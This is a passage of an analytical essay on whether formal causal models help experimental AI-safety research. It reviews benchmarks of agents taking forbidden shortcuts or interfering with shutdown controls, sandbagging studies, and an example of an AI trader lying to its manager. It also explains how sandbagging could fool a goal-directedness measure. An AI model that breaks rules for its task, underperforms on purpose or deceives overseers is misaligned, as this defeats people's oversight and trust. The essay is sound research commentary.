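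Requests from AI laboratories are weaker evidence for the view than they may appear. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) collects problems that members of its alignment team consider important. Most call for measuring or building something, such as evaluations that track real-world impact, monitors for a model's outputs and internal activations, and testbeds for oversight when the reward signal contains errors. But Anthropic does not claim that experimenters can do without formal work. It uses some notation, writing R for the reward used in training and R* for the true one, and warns that a model able to predict the difference may learn to exploit it. It describes some questions about alignment as "vague or ill-defined" even though deployment decisions might depend on them, and it calls the governance of many interacting agents "ripe for theory-driven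 approaches".

### A benchmark built without a diagram

The best evidence for the informal approach is the benchmark in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026). It tests whether models sometimes violate people's instructions because doing so helps achieve a goal. It covers behaviour that theorists associate with convergent instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, along with some similar shortcuts.

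An agent works at a computer terminal on one of seven workplace tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using someone else's resources or interfering with a control that would end the work. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, which the agent discovers from files, logs and tools. A program then scores the final state of the system, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

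The experimenters tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open-weight models from other developers. Each model did every task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the total and most of the differences between variants, and the counts below follow from those figures.

| Variant | Policy on the shortcut | Other conditions | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
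|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden | Baseline: official route open, shortcut useful | 4 (1.9%) |
| B | Forbidden | Monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| C | Vague | As in A | 14 (6.7%) |
| D | Forbidden | Critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| E | Forbidden | Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| F | Permitted | As in A | 17 (8.1%) |
| G | Permitted | Shortcut useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| H | Forbidden | Official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

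Variants A and F differ only in whether the rules allow the shortcut, and F and G differ only in whether the shortcut helps with the task. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped and once if it did not. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the cases, so a different choice of tasks or models could change the average a great deal.

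An audit of the 86 cases found that 83 were shortcuts taken to do the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant limits before it acted. Two of the three exceptions appear to be false alarms, in which a harmless command contained a word that the detector treated as tampering. AI models did most of the audit, and nobody has yet checked their classifications against human judgement.

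In a follow-up, the two Gemini models faced three of the tasks again with the official route blocked, and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, an explicit rule in the prompt, and an authorised way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18. These samples are small, but a developer can use the result without a theory of agency.

The benchmark does well on testability, since any of these comparisons could have come out differently, but less well on fidelity. Theorists fear that agents with almost any final goal would resist shutdown, whereas these agents took shortcuts to finish an assigned task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that a behavior's usefulness for one task does not establish convergence across goals, and found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

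### What a diagram would have supplied

The benchmark's designers used no causal influence diagrams and cited no papers from the Causal Incentives Working Group. They mention formal work on power-seeking in one sentence, as a theoretical basis for treating their question as well-defined. They call the incentives in their tasks "environment-grounded", meaning that the temptation comes from the files, deadlines and blocked routes rather than from the prompt.

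The benchmark's designers arrived at the comparison between F and G without drawing a diagram, though they could have derived it from *Agent Incentives*, which had appeared five years earlier. In a simple diagram of the benchmark, the decision is whether to take the shortcut. Arrows run from the decision to task completion and to compliance with the rules, and both affect the utility. Permission removes the arrow to compliance, and making the shortcut useless removes the arrow to completion. In G, an agent that cares only about finishing the task therefore has no reason to take the shortcut.

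A diagram with some rough numbers might have improved the test of stakes. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for finishing the task and loses c points for breaking a rule. When the official route was open, models succeeded by it in 95.7% of valid runs. Ignoring any time it saved, a shortcut that always worked would therefore add at most about 0.04 points, and the agent should take it only if c is below that. If finishing becomes ten times as valuable, the threshold rises to about 0.4. With the official route blocked, the threshold is 1 at ordinary stakes and 10 at the higher stakes.

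The benchmark raised the stakes only when the official route was open, when even a perfectly calculating agent had little to gain by cheating. Its finding that critical stakes made no difference is therefore weak evidence that models ignore stakes. A better test would raise the stakes with the official route blocked. The design also lacks a variant in which the shortcut is forbidden and useless, so it measures the effect of usefulness only when the shortcut is allowed. A table of all the combinations would have shown both gaps, but the incentive model explains why the first one matters.

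The diagram would not have helped to make the files realistic, the scoring reliable or the instructions clear, and those tasks probably took most of the work. Steiner's objection that the contents of the boxes matter more than the arrows is persuasive here.

### Where the formal vocabulary turns up

Other experimenters do use formal models of incentives, though not necessarily causal ones. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) starts from the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams, in which people put in too little effort because they bear the whole burden of it but receive only part of the benefit. In Malenfant's game, an agent can earn 0.35 points by answering its own question. It can instead give up k points to discover a danger that threatens its partner, which secures a team reward worth 1 point in total. If the agent's share of that reward is α, it gains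 more by helping only when α is greater than 0.35 + k. When k is 0.10, the agent needs a share of more than 45%.

Malenfant measured the share at which each model began to help, for nine costs. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average, Nemotron-3 Ultra's by 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.030. Two other models helped more than half the time in every condition. One of them, Fable 5, helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lost it points, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. The switching point passes the test suggested by Galison's story of the geometers, and the prediction failed for some models.

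Malenfant also found a case where the theory stopped applying. After automatic optimisation of its prompts, Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team's success rate from 22.2% to 100% and almost stopped looking for the danger. It had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%. An influence diagram could represent the pattern as an arrow from the visible values to the hidden danger, and "value of information" is the right term for what looking had lost. But Malenfant explains this loss with an equation for the gain from looking, and the paper cites no work on causal influence diagrams.

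Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, cites Everitt and colleagues only to mark a contrast. Su calls their analysis "descriptive" because it identifies the incentives a system already has. Su instead wants to give personal assistants new incentives by tying their computing budget and permissions to verified performance. The paper therefore uses a model of an employer and an employee whose effort is hidden. One result is that a promised reward cannot change an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Everitt and colleagues could have expressed much the same idea as a missing path in a graph. In Su's experiment with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

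The diagrams matter more in theoretical papers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state its problem, so they are part of the argument. Benthall and Lujan build on the same tradition, which they trace to Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, and apply it to economics, where they say causal graphs have been slow to catch on.

Of these five papers from 2026, the two theoretical ones use the diagrams, one cites them but does not apply them, and the two that are mainly experimental do not use them. This is a small sample, and a different selection could be more favorable to the diagrams. Still, the pattern agrees with Carey's earlier remark that few people had tried to use the incentive concepts in practice. The papers offer little evidence that theory and experiment share the diagrams, and they suggest that experimenters who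 want a formal model of incentives may find economics more convenient.

### One result, two readings

Critics of the informal approach reply that undefined terms let people interpret the same result in opposite ways. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers assumed they would recognize language when they saw it. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. The paper argues that this is formally equivalent to many reported findings of scheming, yet nobody would consider it a threat to humanity. There are similar disagreements in research on deception.

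The clarified prompt also does not fully settle the shutdown case. It showed that the models would accept shutdown when told to, which is good news for developers. But a model might accept shutdown because it has no interest in staying on, or because an explicit instruction overrides a weak interest. Experimenters could use the definition of an instrumental control incentive to design another test, in which the instructions are unclear and the task will be completed whether or not the model stays on. Any resistance that remained could not be a means of finishing the task.

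Kroiz and colleagues' work on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, raises a similar difficulty. They told models that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would lead to unlearning (training that removes abilities) instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it had misread a sentence in the prompt as a request for a low score. Two revised prompts reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. They conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the behaviour.

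But besides clarifying the user's intent, both revisions made the document longer. One added a comment above the section on consequences telling models to ignore it, and the other moved that section into a list of changes at the end. A model that wanted to avoid unlearning might have scored higher because it paid less attention to the threat. A causal graph with separate nodes for what the user wants and what the model believes about the consequences would have made it obvious that the revisions could affect both. Kroiz and colleagues may well be right about R1, but an experiment that changed only the misleading sentence would be more convincing.

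Some experimenters have run into the same difficulty on their own. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments and varied 12 factors that might affect unsanctioned behaviour. They classed six factors as strategic, including a conflict between the AI's goals and its operators', and six as non-strategic, including the date and an explicit instruction not to misbehave. Each group explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that testing other factors might have given a different split, and that how to distinguish strategic from non-strategic factors is an open question.

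The instruction not to misbehave shows why strategic and non-strategic factors are hard to separate. The researchers called it non-strategic because it leaves the incentives in the environment unchanged. For an AI that wants to obey its operators, however, the instruction does change which action is best. An influence diagram would require the researchers to specify a utility before they sorted the factors. It would not establish which utility was correct, but readers could see how the classification depended on that choice.

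The results also do not show why goal conflict increases unsanctioned behaviour. The models may be pursuing goals of their own, or the conflict may only draw their attention to an opportunity. UK AISI wants models of AI decision-making that could distinguish such explanations, and Järviniemi and colleagues call for turning theoretical frameworks "into empirically testable forms". They do not ask for causal influence diagrams in particular. Any framework they adopt will need some way to infer from a system's behaviour whether it has a goal and, if so, which one.

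## Can a definition pick out agents and their goals?

In a causal influence diagram, the analyst chooses which node represents the agent's decision and which represents its utility. An experimenter testing whether a system has a goal cannot start by assuming one. Since 2022, Tom Everitt and co-authors have proposed three definitions that would let an experiment determine whether a system has a goal. The later two each fix a fault in earlier work, but they leave out part of what theorists mean by a goal.

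### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets the price that maximises its profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe perfectly also produces the best possible result for some objective, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

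An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if an objective function helps compress the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition considers only what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent. It also fails for a single yes-or-no choice, whose description is too short to compress.

The test for adaptation uses a mechanised causal graph, in which each variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, that holds the variable's rule. An arrow between two mechanisms shows that one rule depends on the other. Most physical mechanisms are independent. For example, the law that relates temperature to altitude is the same however high a country's towns are. An agent's decision rule, however, depends on the mechanisms of the things the decision affects.

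Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose (X) only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30, so it goes right. An experimenter then changes the mechanisms and lets the mouse learn about each change over many trials.

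| Change | Response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The ice carries the mouse to the opposite side 75% of the time | Switches to left | The decision rule depends on the mechanism of X |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | Switches to left | The decision rule depends on the mechanism of U |
| The mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up, and the ice then changes | None | Position mattered only as a means to cheese |
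| A coin toss decides where the mouse ends up, and the cheese then moves | None | The cheese's location mattered only because the mouse's choice affected whether it got the cheese |

An arrow between mechanisms is *terminal* if it remains when the experimenter cuts off the effects of the variable whose mechanism it comes from, and disappears when she cuts off the effects of the variable whose mechanism it leads to. Here the arrow from U's mechanism to D's is terminal, but the one from X's is not. The procedure labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

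Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can impose any rule they like on any variable. The basic search for arrows also requires many interventions, because for each pair of variables it fixes all the others at every possible combination of values. With 20 two-valued variables, that could mean 262,144 combinations for a single pair, although more efficient algorithms exist.

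The definition preserves Scott Garrabrant's informal idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. The mouse moves before it reaches the cheese, but the arrow between the mechanisms runs from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. The definition leaves out much of what Richard Ngo included in goal-directedness, such as self-awareness, planning and the scale of a system's aims, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that his notion is much stronger.

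The definition also has a surprising implication for trained systems. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. Similarly, the process of reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces usually is not, because the policy stops changing when training ends. This is awkward for theorists of inner misalignment, who worry about what the trained model itself will pursue.

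Language models may be an exception. Their weights are fixed when people use them, but they may still adapt without retraining. An experimenter can easily test this by stating in the prompt that a command now has the opposite effect and checking whether the model changes its actions accordingly.

### A correction to incentive analysis

Kenton and colleagues also used mechanised graphs to check the older diagrams, and found a problem with the redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives*. If the developers trained its click predictor on ordinary data, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictor, and then the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph therefore has a path from the mechanism for influenced opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the decision rule. The system would then adapt to the ways it can influence people, even though the ordinary diagram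 rules out any incentive to influence them.

They conclude that analysts can trust the graphical criteria only if no mechanisms except those of decisions have incoming arrows. This is a severe restriction for machine learning, where developers fit many components to data. But it lets an experimenter check an assumption about how the predictor was built. She can change how simulated users react, retrain the system and see whether its policy changes.

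The procedure also gives a clearer diagram of the actor-critic system from Paul Christiano's objection. It finds two agents, an actor that maximises the critic's score and a critic that tries to predict the reward accurately. It rejects the diagram in which only the critic is an agent. That diagram had hidden the system's influence on its environment. The single-agent criteria do not apply to the corrected diagram. A coarser diagram that omits the critic is also accurate, and it has one agent, with the expected incentive to control the state. Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility therefore depends on which other variables the analyst includes. If she leaves out the real utility, the procedure will label that variable's direct causes as utilities instead.

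### Goals as predictions

A procedure that sorts systems into agents and non-agents cannot show that one is more goal-directed than another. It also needs someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids both limitations with a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

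To predict behaviour from a utility function, one needs to know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that a policy could attain, they find the most random policy that attains it. When there is only one decision, this policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a large β means almost always choosing the best option. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

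MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with n options. The maximum is over the most-random policies π* just described, and the average is over what the system actually does. The score therefore measures how much better the best goal-based prediction is than one that treats every option as equally likely.

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = log 2, which also gives a probability of 80%. The score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, using natural logarithms, which is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores zero. The scores measure evidence for the goal hypothesis over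 coin-tossing. After ten trials, the first mouse's behaviour would typically favour the goal hypothesis by about 7 to 1, and the behaviour of the mouse that always goes towards the cheese would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utility function by ten does not change the score. If the utility function is unknown, the analyst can search a class of utility functions for the highest score.

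MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the policy more random, the score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an optimal policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that reward. A search over other utility functions still found high scores, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

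Researchers can compute this score without drawing a causal graph, provided they can run different policies in the environment, so it is more practical than the discovery procedure. However, it mixes goals with ability. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, but it may have an excellent nose and little interest in cheese, or a poor nose and a lot of interest. An analyst could fix this case by adding the smell as a variable. A keen mouse would then score 0.69 because it would follow every smell, which is the best it can do with its information. But no equally simple variable can be added when the agent is weak at planning or arithmetic.

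The score also omits the counterfactual part of the 2022 definition, because it measures behaviour only in the conditions the analyst sampled. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" would get the same score, and only an intervention such as moving the coin can tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work.

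### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of the argument consists of variations on the story of the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese, because every strategy is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues had already largely answered this by proving that a system scores zero for goal-directedness towards any utility it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal, and zero is the right score, because the behaviour provides no evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese. A hungry mouse may still be looking for some,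 but an experimenter would have to put cheese in the maze to find out. A stone would also score zero, because it has only one option and log 1 − log 1 = 0.

In another variation, the cheese becomes a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say the theorem may or may not apply, depending on how one models the mouse's influence. It does not apply to a graph in which the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects its utility. But the definition still gives zero, because every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that attains it is a coin toss, which predicts no better than chance. The zero depends on a fixed utility for ending up in the black hole. If the analyst also allows utilities that depend on the route, a mouse that always turns left will score highly for wanting to go left.

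Their objection about how finely one specifies a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In CliffWorld, a narrower goal scored higher than the one the experimenters had set. A theorem in the same paper shows that if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through the cheese, its score for cheese is always at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. The score therefore cannot identify relieving hunger as the ultimate goal, and theorists need to identify ultimate goals to tell an AI that wants power for its own sake from one that wants it as a means.

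The discovery procedure does better here. An experimenter can make the cheese stop relieving hunger, let the mouse learn this, and see whether it still goes to the cheese. But this test distinguishes between only two candidate goals, and someone has to think of both first.

In the last variation, two mice smell the cheese, see each other's moves and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph contains a cycle, which ordinary influence diagrams cannot contain. Methods that look for equilibria can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Existing work partly answers this objection. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the cycle between moves disappears. Each mouse's rule may still depend on the other's, but mechanised graphs can contain cycles between mechanisms. The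 procedure should identify two competing mice as two agents if they meet its assumptions.

Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure merges agents that share a utility, so it would treat two mice with the same utility as one agent. In their example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it labels a human and a robot as a single agent. This is a serious mistake for a safety tool. The procedure also still requires computing equilibria, which can take a lot of computation.

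The disagreement about objectivity is smaller than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, but they accept that it may be useful if people state the model's assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing agents in realistic simulations without trying to define their goals, but somebody would still have to decide which behaviour was worth recording.

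### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures for confusing what a system tries to do with what it can do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with the model's capabilities − random return).

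A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose two models must each build the tallest tower they can from two of five blocks, whose heights are between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random average 15 cm in total, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Model A can measure blocks well enough to average 17.4 cm but manages only 16.6 cm, so it scores 1.6/2.4 = 0.67. Model B measures less accurately and could average 16.5 cm at best. It does, so it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter on average than Model A's.

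The real experiments used blocks of these heights in a simulated environment called Blocksworld. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and a model can measure a block any number of times.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
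| Plan and Execute | Make such a division and build it, despite distractions and random changes to its actions |
| Combined | The same, but measuring the heights first |

To estimate each model's capabilities, the experimenters tested its component skills separately. For example, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded the error. They then ran 10,000 simulations, adding errors of this size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result was the return the model could have achieved.

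Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times each with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to full goal-directedness. No model clearly reached it on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance.

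Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which was wrong by at least 1.32 cm because no block was taller than 10 cm.

A model's score depended on more than its performance. On Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built towers as well in the full task as in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still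 fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The Gemini models generally did better when they went through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation than when they did the full task, so conversation length was not the main explanation for the shortfall.

All of these models are now old, and the experimenters had to leave out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. For both reasons, the results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

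The method depends on models trying harder at small tasks than at large ones. A model that deliberately did badly on the subtasks would lower the estimate of its capabilities and so raise its score. If Model A underperformed on measuring until its apparent limit was 16.6 cm, it would score 1 without building better towers. Without another check for sandbagging, the measure could mislead people about the models that worry theorists most.

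The more serious loss is that the score applies only to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also have goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, which could explain why it takes so few measurements. A model with a hidden objective could stack blocks with full effort and get a perfect score, so developers can't use the score to find out what an AI wants. It is still a good test of diligence, which matters for safety because an AI has to be persistent to pursue long-term goals by unsafe means.

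The three definitions give quite different results for the same cases. The table uses utilities of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

| Case | Would it adapt? | Maximum-entropy score | Capability-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse with a perfect nose that goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Needs an intervention | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Mouse that does the same because its nose is right 80% of the time | Needs an intervention | 0.19, or 0.69 if smell is a variable | 1 |
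| Fixed policy that always reaches the cheese | No, unless its training counts | 0.69 | 1 |
| Mouse that could reach the cheese but always avoids it | Needs an intervention | 0.69 | −1 |
| Mouse that ends up in the black hole either way | Needs an intervention | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that controlling for capability might deal with the stone and the black hole, but the formula divides zero by zero in both cases and so gives no score. This does little harm in practice, since nobody would choose a task on which effort makes no difference.

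### Looking inside the agent

Behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's goal, and Alexis Bellot and colleagues have proved limits on what anyone can infer from it. An agent that takes a wrong turn may not care about its destination, or it may have a bad map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases by reading the agent's map from the model's internal representations.

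In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. More walls also made it less accurate. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance.

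These transformations show that the agent was not relying on a particular layout, but they do not test whether it would adapt in the sense of *Discovering Agents*. They change what the agent sees, but "up" still moves it up. The experiments with keys came closer to testing adaptation. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key in every run and always reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the agent collected the key in only 17% of runs. Its policy therefore changed greatly when the key's effect changed, although 75% of its suboptimal moves in the grids without a door were still towards the key.

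In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of its assigned task. If an agent with no preference would take each path half the time, the choice of path gives a maximum-entropy score for collecting keys of about 0.06, out of a possible 0.69. This is evidence that the agent tends to pick up keys, but only weak evidence that collecting them is a second goal.

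To recover the agent's map, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it started to reason about a move. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from them what each square contained. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. In 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Even in the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. It was much less accurate about walls. With activations recorded after the reasoning, overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

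This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to find goals inside a network. Rajcic and Søgaard had tried something similar with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, but their classifiers could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. They argue that systems can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it, though they concede that their classifiers may have been inadequate. The two results are compatible, because reading a map from one model's activations is easier than recognising a goal across many networks.

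Arghal and colleagues then judged the agent's moves against the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The test is clever because it separates an agent's goal from its beliefs, which theorists have long wanted to do.

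But the figure should be compared with a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a map that misplaced the goal would still make some wrong moves look right. The real grid also explained about 87% of the agent's moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. The map did better when the experimenters accepted moves that were optimal for any of several likely positions, but adding positions makes a match easier whatever the agent believes.

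They also looked for plans in the agent's activations. A decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activations before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the agent's route several steps ahead.

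None of this shows that the agent uses the decoded map, because the experimenters could not yet intervene on it. They tried replacing activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing one layer's activations at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either in the part of the prompt that describes the grid or immediately before the answer.

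The probe also finds a goal that was already in the prompt. A model that wasn't trying to reach the goal square would probably still represent the square's location. The useless key is better for studying unstated goals because nobody asked the model to collect it. An experimenter could tell the model that the key does nothing, or that picking it up takes a move, and see how often the model still makes a detour to collect it.

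## Can deception, honesty and latent knowledge be defined and tested?

Developers who cannot read an AI's goals from its behaviour or activations could ask the AI, if they could trust the answer. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and co-authors have used causal models to define intention, deception and honesty precisely enough for an experimenter to look for each. Applying the definitions to language models is harder, partly because adding a sentence to a prompt rarely changes only one thing.

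### Intended outcomes and side effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by asking what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to be paid anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

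The formal version compares the agent's policy π with some other policy π′ that it could have followed. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcomes in Y as they would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The set may need several members, since someone might give to charity for three reasons when no single one would be enough.

Suppose an AI trader has made £100 from an inside tip, and its manager will take the money back if she learns about the tip. The trader denies having had one and keeps the £100. If it had admitted the tip and the manager had believed the trade was clean anyway, it would still have kept the £100, so it intended her false belief. The denial also made its report shorter, but an equally short report that admitted the tip would have earned nothing, so the trader did not intend to make the report shorter.

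Ward, Francesco Belardinelli, Francesca Toni and Everitt defined deception in 2023 as intentionally causing another agent to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. The trader meets this definition because it knows about the tip. A trader that had misread its own records would not meet it, nor would one that gained nothing from its false statement. To apply the definition to machines, they count a system as believing a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false.

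Intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so an agent cannot intend to change a person's belief unless a directed path runs from its decision through that belief to its utility. But the graph must show the world as the agent sees it. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his own model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle are different people.

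### Guaranteeing an outcome to a language model

Experimenters can rarely inspect an AI's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

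The experimenters first applied the test to the agents from the CoinRun experiments. The agent that ran to the right kept doing so even when they put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was within reach, so it did intend to get the coin. In principle, they should also have checked every combination of outcomes that included the coin, but this was not feasible.

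The other tests are example conversations with GPT-4, now several generations old, with no success rates. In one, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change means GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help.

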